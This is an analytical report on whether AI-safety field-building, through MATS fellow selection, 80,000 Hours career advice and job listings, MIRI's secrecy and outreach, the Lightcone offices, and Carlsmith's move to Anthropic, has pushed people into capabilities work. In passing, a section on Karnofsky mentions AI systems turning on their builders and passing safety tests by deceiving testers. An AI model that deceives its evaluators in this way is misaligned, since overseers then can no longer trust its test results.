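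In 2023, MATS required participants to write a research plan that named the danger they were working on and explained how their project would reduce it. Kidd presented this as a way to counter deference, but it could also expose projects that would mainly make models more capable. In 2026, an interviewer asked him how MATS accounts for that risk when choosing research and mentors. Kidd replied that safety research can't avoid helping capabilities, and he didn't describe any way of screening out projects that help too much. A committee of 20 to 40 researchers and heads of organisations rates mentor applicants. It could mark down proposals that seem likely to speed up AI, though the history of human feedback suggests that even experts would often guess wrong.

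### Choosing people who care

MATS asked applicants for its summer 2026 round to rank a list of AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the mentors' decisions. The last column is each group's size multiplied by its success rate.

| Applicants by score | Average score | Share whom a mentor ranked | Number ranked |
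|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

Mentors were four times as likely to rank applicants with the highest scores as those with the lowest, but the score predicts only modestly well. In a randomly chosen pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one has the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A count of the kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in does hardly better than chance, at 53%.

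MATS's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that most of the effect comes from the early stages of selection, before mentors choose. Among finalists for empirical research, the score still identifies the ranked applicant 61% of the time, so mentors apparently favoured high scorers too, knowingly or not.

But the analysis covers who gets in, not where they work afterwards. The score measures agreement with MATS about which risks matter, and an ambitious applicant can learn the expected answer from a course. Skills count for much more. The formula that decided who reached the final stage for empirical research weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Concern about AI had no weight of its own, so those who got through were largely people a pretraining team would also want.

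MATS cites an internal memo in which Chris Ackerman argues for much stricter filtering on commitment to AI safety. If MATS had turned away everyone who scored in the lowest two-fifths, it would have lost about 40 of the 188 applicants whom mentors ranked, or 21%. That is a lot to lose unless low scorers go into capabilities work more often. MATS could find out by keeping the scores and checking what its fellows are doing two years later. But if 10 of the 120 fellows in one round went into capabilities work, chance could easily hide a link as strong as the one between scores and selection, so MATS would need about four rounds of that size to have a good chance of detecting it.

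### What 80,000 Hours tells people about lab jobs

80,000 Hours published a guide in June 2023 to working at leading AI labs. It called such work an important option whose effects were hard to assess, and said many of the roles could be very good for reducing the risk of catastrophe. The version online in May 2024, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, had much the same summary. It listed the chance to shape a company's approach to safety among the advantages, and stiff competition for jobs as the first drawback.

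80,000 Hours decided that month to revise the guide. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events over the intervening year had made the charity more concerned about these jobs. The revised guide, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), came out in August 2024 and has had only smaller changes since. It refers to "some" high-impact roles, where the earlier version referred to "many". 80,000 Hours now lists the risk of speeding up dangerous AI first among the drawbacks. It no longer lists the chance to shape the company as an advantage, and warns that this chance probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job.

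80,000 Hours concludes in the guide that "it's complicated", but its advice about particular jobs is fairly definite. It recommends safety research, some policy work and information security. It advises against jobs building more powerful models, and against marketing, fundraising, human resources and most other work that helps the company succeed, unless readers trust its leaders enough to want that. Its rule of thumb, with some exceptions, is to avoid work if speeding up AI is a primary effect.

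It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that makes an offer presumably thinks the candidate is better than the next person on its list, and fast hiring at high salaries suggests the labs are short of talent. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that one person's refusal has some effect, which could be tiny.

80,000 Hours says that training larger models speeds up AI the most and that work after pretraining matters less. This part of its advice was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. Researchers such as Sholto Douglas have since been scaling up reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining and can make a model far more capable. A reader who follows the old advice could accept one of the most consequential capabilities jobs at a lab and think it fairly harmless.

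The guide also discusses doing capabilities work first as a way to learn. It quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more researcher would add only one part in 6,000. The adviser argued that the experience, meanwhile, could make that person much better at safety work later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning but doesn't rule it out. The arithmetic has the same flaw as Kidd's remark about image generation, because an engineer on a frontier lab's pretraining team isn't an average conference author.

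The guide suggests that people who do join keep friends outside the company, save enough to be able to quit, and watch for changes in the job. The last warning is based on what 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles instead.

All this is sensible, but the evidence for it is three surveys of experts about what people should do. 80,000 Hours also advises people individually, so it could find out what they did. It could randomly choose half of those who join labs, offer them a follow-up call after a year, and later compare how many in each half had moved into capabilities work.

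### The dispute over listing OpenAI jobs

80,000 Hours' job board probably reaches more applicants when they are deciding where to work than its guide does. In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI altogether. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the team working on how to control superintelligence, but gave the team far less and disbanded it when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left. OpenAI had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they needed unusual judgement and independence, which a job board can't select for.

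Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that a listing was not an endorsement. About a month earlier, the job board had tightened its rule for OpenAI to allow only jobs in information security and jobs working directly on safety. The security jobs are easier to justify, because even if a company is reckless, the world is better off if nobody steals its models.

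Raemon then asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI called a capabilities job "alignment". One role on the board involved writing fast machine learning code, running experiments and pushing the frontier of what language models could do. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities job. Barnes answered that he had begun to judge jobs by team, and didn't expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be outright lies. He said he would stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety.

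This rule is better than going by job titles, because an outsider can check what a team publishes. But a team can hire many people through the job board in a year, and it can publish good safety research while most of its staff work on products. Barnes saw that danger himself with OpenAI's Safety Systems team. The rule also can't do anything about a safety researcher who changes teams after six months. Raemon's more basic objection was that a company that had broken its promise of computing power shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt about its job descriptions.

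Another participant doubted that the listings mattered much, since anyone qualified for safety jobs at OpenAI would already know about them. If so, removing the listings would hardly change who works there, and the people most likely to notice would be inexperienced readers who take a listing as advice. Barnes later rewrote the notice that accompanied OpenAI's jobs, and Raemon thought the new version was better.

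80,000 Hours could check Barnes's rule with little extra work. It already counts the people who find work through its job board, and it could ask those at frontier labs a year later what they work on. If a third of the people hired into "safety" roles were by then making models more capable, the rule would be too loose.

### What a funder could require

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both MATS and 80,000 Hours, so it could ask both for such figures. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal asks critics to judge projects one by one rather than dismiss all field-building. She thinks its benefits have outweighed its harms so far, even counting Bankman-Fried's fraud. She also told a reader that most programmes would add far more to work on catastrophic risks than to the pace of AI development.

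She may be right, but that is a prediction, and her post doesn't mention requiring grantees to limit or even count the people they lose to capabilities work. A simple condition would be that programmes publish how many former participants work in safety, how many work in capabilities and how many they couldn't trace. Programmes would be tempted to count doubtful cases as safety, so the funder would have to check a sample itself. Even a rough count of everyone would be much more useful than the present figures, which range from 8 to 56 safety graduates for each capabilities graduate.

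Funders could also pay people while they wait for a safety job. One reader of Bergal's post proposed a kind of insurance for people who leave work to start a field-building project. If the project failed and they couldn't find another decent job, they would get $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The same idea might suit graduates who can train models but can't find safety work. Paying 20 of them $4,000 a month for six months would cost $480,000, about 0.3% of what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. If more than 20 applied, choosing recipients by lottery would show whether the money kept people out of capabilities work or only delayed their move into it.

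### Habryka's rule of thumb

Habryka's rough test of a programme is where it sends people, rather than whether it has safeguards like these. He distrusts places that reward people for building more powerful AI or for gaining power themselves. He called the test only the best short version of his view, and expected exceptions on both sides. In the same discussion, he wrote that the biggest problem with most field-building is that it undermines what other field-building has achieved.

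80,000 Hours mostly judges a job by the work involved, while Habryka judges it by the employer, so they would disagree about an interpretability researcher at a frontier lab. 80,000 Hours would consider her work some of the most useful available. Habryka would worry about her colleagues, her shares and her next promotion, because they all depend on the company's success. His rule applies even if she is sincere, which makes it more plausible than a theory that people join labs under false pretences.

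It also implies that safety researchers who join labs should move into capabilities work more often than similar researchers who join non-profits. Employment histories like those Clay collected would be a start on testing this, but people who choose labs may already have been keener on building AI. The fairest comparison, which nobody seems to have made, would be between researchers who had offers from both and chose differently.

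A programme's standing under this rule can change with the job market. Most of the MATS graduates Clay found in AI safety worked for non-profits. But Kidd said in 2026 that Anthropic's alignment team was tripling every year while FAR AI, a non-profit, was doubling. If jobs at labs keep growing faster, MATS will send a larger share of its graduates to places Habryka distrusts, even if it picks and trains them as before.

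### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. Before joining, he published a long explanation that is unusually useful because it includes the arguments against his decision.

One objection to the work is that a future AI that kills people will probably be disobeying its instructions, so better instructions may not reduce the main danger. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but replies that even an obedient AI could do terrible things if its makers specified the wrong goals. He adds that the content of the instructions may affect how well training instils them, and that it also matters for preventing misuse by people seeking power. He also expects to learn a lot from seeing a lab up close.

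He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think this question settles whether he should work there, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view. Some critics want AI development stopped or slowed, and think the best place to work for that is outside the labs. He answers that safety research has to continue too, and that a lab can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He accepts the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers, but joins anyway.

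Carlsmith's reasoning does not depend on Anthropic being safe. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The only justification he accepts for trying to build it is that someone else will do it otherwise. That is the second step of the careful builder's argument, but he wants governments and companies to make it false by agreeing that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand how to do so safely.

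The critics' best reply is that insiders have less influence than they expect. Raemon made this case about OpenAI, where two waves of safety staff had left. Some in the second wave said they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AGI approached. Raemon thought the case against Anthropic was less clear. But Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic might need to drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would. Three months after Carlsmith joined Anthropic, the company gave up its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. This is evidence against relying on the company to stop, though he may still have had influence on other things.

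Carlsmith's choice may also influence other people's. A young researcher who hears that someone so worried about AI has joined a lab could reasonably conclude that joining is fine. Carlsmith published an essay about his doubts partly to prevent this, and 80,000 Hours now recommends it to readers considering such a job. But many more people will hear that he joined without learning about his doubts.

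He has taken some precautions against changing his mind for bad reasons. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but not his other writing about AI. He plans to make sure he can afford to leave, to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and to quit if he decides he has made a mistake. But someone whose views had drifted might not notice any mistake. Outsiders can at least compare his published estimate of the danger with what he says later. If other safety researchers recorded their estimates before joining labs, and a similar group did so before taking jobs elsewhere, asking both groups again two years later would show whether working at a lab makes people less worried.

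## What writers and organisers changed

Training programmes and career advisers mostly deal with people who already take AI risk seriously. People who write about the risk, or run the places where others discuss it, have some control over who first hears about it. Several have publicly regretted some of the results, and some have changed what they say and to whom.

### Yudkowsky's account of his own part

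In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that MIRI had some effects that they "now regard with ambivalence or regret". One example is the introduction of DeepMind's founders to their first major funder, which they state as fact. The other is Yudkowsky's part in starting OpenAI, which they present only as something Altman "once claimed".

This is good evidence that the introduction happened, since Yudkowsky made it himself and gains nothing by admitting it.

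Yudkowsky and Soares also write that, years before today's AI companies existed, people who wanted to build very capable AI "needed to dismiss" MIRI's warnings. This fits Mechanize's founders, who read the arguments and rejected them, but not Mann or Altman, who both took *Superintelligence* seriously. Leaving out people like them makes the warnings look like more of an obstacle to the labs than they were. MIRI similarly says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", which is different from saying that they contributed to it.

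MIRI is more candid about its earliest years. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) says that its founders set out in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and in about 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities, including the rationalist community. The introduction to Thiel therefore came out of MIRI's community-building, when it was already worried about AI.

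### Research kept private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. Soares didn't know whether the answers would also help people build such systems. He thought they might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI should spread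 its results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them could speed AI up if they were like probability theory. It might take five or ten years to find out which they were.

This fear was only one of the reasons for the secrecy. Researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought in case their ideas proved dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing for outsiders also took time, and hardly any machine learning researchers used the results. Soares expected the secrecy to make it harder to hire people, get useful criticism and raise money.

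The policy could stop technical ideas from leaking, but the complaint about AI risk writing is mostly that it persuaded people AGI was worth building. Soares cited *Superintelligence* with approval, as an example of how fast ideas can spread among scientists once someone has made them clear. The book's ideas also reached Musk and Altman. MIRI did step back from outreach in 2018, but Soares said this was because many others were already doing it and MIRI was better at research. He still thought well-targeted outreach could be highly valuable.

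It is hard to know whether the secrecy prevented anything. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", so MIRI may have had little that a lab could have used.

### The Lightcone offices

In August 2021, Oliver Habryka's team opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, a shared workspace for people working on AI risk, effective altruism and rationality. About 500 to 600 people used the offices, including MATS participants, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. In January 2023, Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told members that the offices would close in March. They later published their messages explaining why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023).

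In the short statement that accompanied the announcement, Habryka said that his trust in the community had greatly declined, partly because of FTX's collapse, and that he could no longer justify putting so much effort into work that "pretty indiscriminately" helped it grow. He didn't mention faster AI development.

He raised the worry about AI in his longer messages. He wrote one of them in October 2022, before FTX failed and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither event can have prompted it. In it he said that one of the main effects of talking about AI alignment had been to get more people "really hyped about AGI" and interested in racing towards it, and that knowing about the risk didn't seem to have made people more hesitant. But this was one item in a long list that also included social cliques, aggressive recruitment by effective altruists and requests that he censor LessWrong.

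Pace's reasons had more to do with the offices themselves. Running two sites took too much of his time, members started few projects together, and more of the newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. He also disliked that OpenAI, Anthropic and FTX were among the main projects to benefit from the community's resources.

Worry about speeding up AI was part of Habryka's reasoning, but the closure had several other causes. His claim about hype was also an impression. Someone who runs an office for people working on AI risk meets the enthusiasts, but seldom meets a programmer who read a warning and stayed in another field. Closing the offices in 2023 could only affect people who might have passed through later, not the founding of OpenAI in 2015.

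The team later opened Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts conferences and programmes. When a reader asked how it differed from the offices, the team said that Lighthaven charges for most things, has 10 to 20 permanent residents instead of a hundred or more, and chooses more carefully whom it supports. Charging gives people less reason to flatter those who allocate the space. But people who build AI can afford the fees better than most, so Lighthaven can avoid helping them only through its choice of guests.

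### Karnofsky's advice

On 25 January 2023, the day before Habryka and Pace sent their messages, Holden Karnofsky published *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), which gave advice to people who wanted to talk about AI risk. He imagined someone telling a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it too quickly could be dangerous. The friend understands the first point more easily and sets out to make sure that the right people or the right country build it first.

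Karnofsky described this as choosing the competition frame, which focuses on who gets powerful AI first, over the caution frame, which focuses on the risk that everyone loses if developers rush. He wrote that he had seen something like this in "multiple significant instances", but he gave no examples, so outsiders can't check how closely those instances matched his story.

He was reluctant to see people spread only the message that AI will be hugely important, perhaps soon. He had similar doubts about calling AI dangerous without explaining how, because people tend to take "dangerous" to mean "powerful and important". He wanted communicators to explain how an AI system could turn on the people who built it and could pass safety tests by deceiving the testers. Someone who understands this has less reason to think building AI first would keep them safe.

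Karnofsky had tried to take such precautions in his earlier essays on AI. He called the series *The Most Important Century* partly because he expected a time frame of a century to be less exciting to the people he worried about than to the people he wanted to reach. He published two pieces on misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive. He accepted invitations to podcasts but didn't seek them out. He wasn't sure he had got all the trade-offs right.

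Karnofsky's advice should help most with people who build AI because they have heard only half the argument, and less with careful builders who have heard both halves. A writer trying to deter someone like Mann would also have to persuade him that no lab could solve the problem in time, however good its intentions. Karnofsky was in a poor position to argue that, since he saw merit in both frames, and he joined Anthropic two years later.

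Karnofsky didn't accept that raising awareness had done more harm than good. He thought that without it, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI but almost nobody would have been aware of the main risks, and he considered that situation worse.

### MIRI turns to the public

During 2023 MIRI changed course again, putting policy and communication with a broad audience ahead of research. It explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

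The hope came largely from the reaction to ChatGPT. MIRI had previously aimed most of its outreach at people who might do technical work, and was surprised by how everyone else responded. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a worldwide halt was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum later that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

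In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers. It also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians respond to voters. It planned to keep talking to technical people, partly because they were the best at finding its mistakes. It also asked people who had long known about AI risk, but had kept quiet about it, to start discussing it with friends and family.

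MIRI made the change because it had lost hope in research and seen an opportunity in politics. It did not give its earlier outreach having helped the labs as a reason, so if the new approach draws fewer people into building AI, that is a side effect.

A staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought MIRI's longer-term advantage was in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and decision-makers at the labs would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

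### Whom to tell

People who worry about AI still disagree about whether to address a few carefully chosen people, technical people in general, or the public and lawmakers.

The best argument for warning only a few people is that nobody can take a warning back. A speaker who spends days with a small group can find out who has understood the danger and who is merely excited. Pace similarly wished that he had invited many of the MATS participants in his offices to a four-day workshop and then supported only the best. Soares also believed that conceptual breakthroughs tend to come from small communities.

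But a small audience isn't necessarily a safe one, as Musk's lunch with Hassabis showed. The danger depends on who is in it, and rich or ambitious people are more likely than most to be invited. A small field can also stop making progress. A reader of MIRI's strategy update guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, and thought this was too few to justify giving up.

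Most field-building aims at technical people and tries to explain AI's dangers before its promise. The main argument for targeting technical people is that somebody has to do the safety research. Defenders add that recruiting someone into safety also keeps them out of the AI industry. An engineer who leaves a capabilities team for five years of safety research isn't training larger models during that time, even if the research turns out to be useless.

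That reply is correct for someone who would otherwise have built AI, though his old employer can hire a replacement. It doesn't apply to Neel Nanda, who expected to be a trader. The more serious objection is that the people best able to do safety research are also the ones the labs most want for capabilities work, regardless of which arguments they heard first. Rapid growth may also lower the quality of the research, because newcomers learn from the people already in the field. If most of them work on easy problems, a talented newcomer may never hear about the hard ones.

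Addressing the public avoids much of this, since most voters couldn't train a frontier model but can ask their representatives to slow the labs down. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the most prominent attempt to do this, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, describes its intended readers as people who haven't followed years of internal debates about AI safety. Habryka, who had worried that talk of alignment got people excited about AGI, built the book's website, according to Soares's announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025). His work on the website can be consistent with that worry, because a reader with no technical training can't act on the excitement by joining a research team.

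Governments, however, can join the race. Karnofsky was especially worried about national security officials, who he thought were preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that threaten every country. Yet MIRI particularly hopes to reach policy advisers with national security experience, because some of them know how to think carefully about risk. MIRI argues that nobody can win such a race, but an official who sees only a 10% chance that this is true, and a much higher chance that a rival will win, may want to speed up his own country's programme.

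Some people who want to slow AI down think MIRI's bluntness will backfire. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book, writes that incrementalists think a moderate tone maintains good relations with academia, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages. He adds that each side believes what it says and also thinks that saying it is good public relations. A reader of MIRI's strategy update warned that if alignment research appeared to make progress over the next few years, people who had insisted it was too hard would lose their credibility, and nobody would listen to their other warnings.

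### After ChatGPT

Many of these precautions came too late to reduce attention hazard much. When Karnofsky published his advice and Habryka announced the closure, ChatGPT had been out for about two months, and the public could already see that language models were becoming powerful. A warning issued now adds little to what the labs themselves announce.

Karnofsky's advice has also become easier to follow. The speaker in his story had to begin with AI's power, because a friend who doubted it wouldn't care about the danger, and the friend left before hearing about the danger. Someone who already uses a capable chatbot doesn't need to be convinced that AI is powerful, so the speaker can begin with the danger.

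Warnings can still contain information that encourages people to race. Many people who know that AI is powerful don't know how soon the labs expect AGI, how far ahead a rival country is, or how easily a spy could steal a model. Aschenbrenner's essays were largely about these questions. An author who wants to slow AI down may have to discuss them too, since a lawmaker who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to act this year.

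MIRI still had its reason for keeping technical ideas private after ChatGPT came out, because a person can use a chatbot for years without learning how to build a better one. But Soares had noted in 2018 that this reason is weaker if AGI is near. If the labs can build AGI with existing methods, a new theory from MIRI is less likely to influence how they build it.
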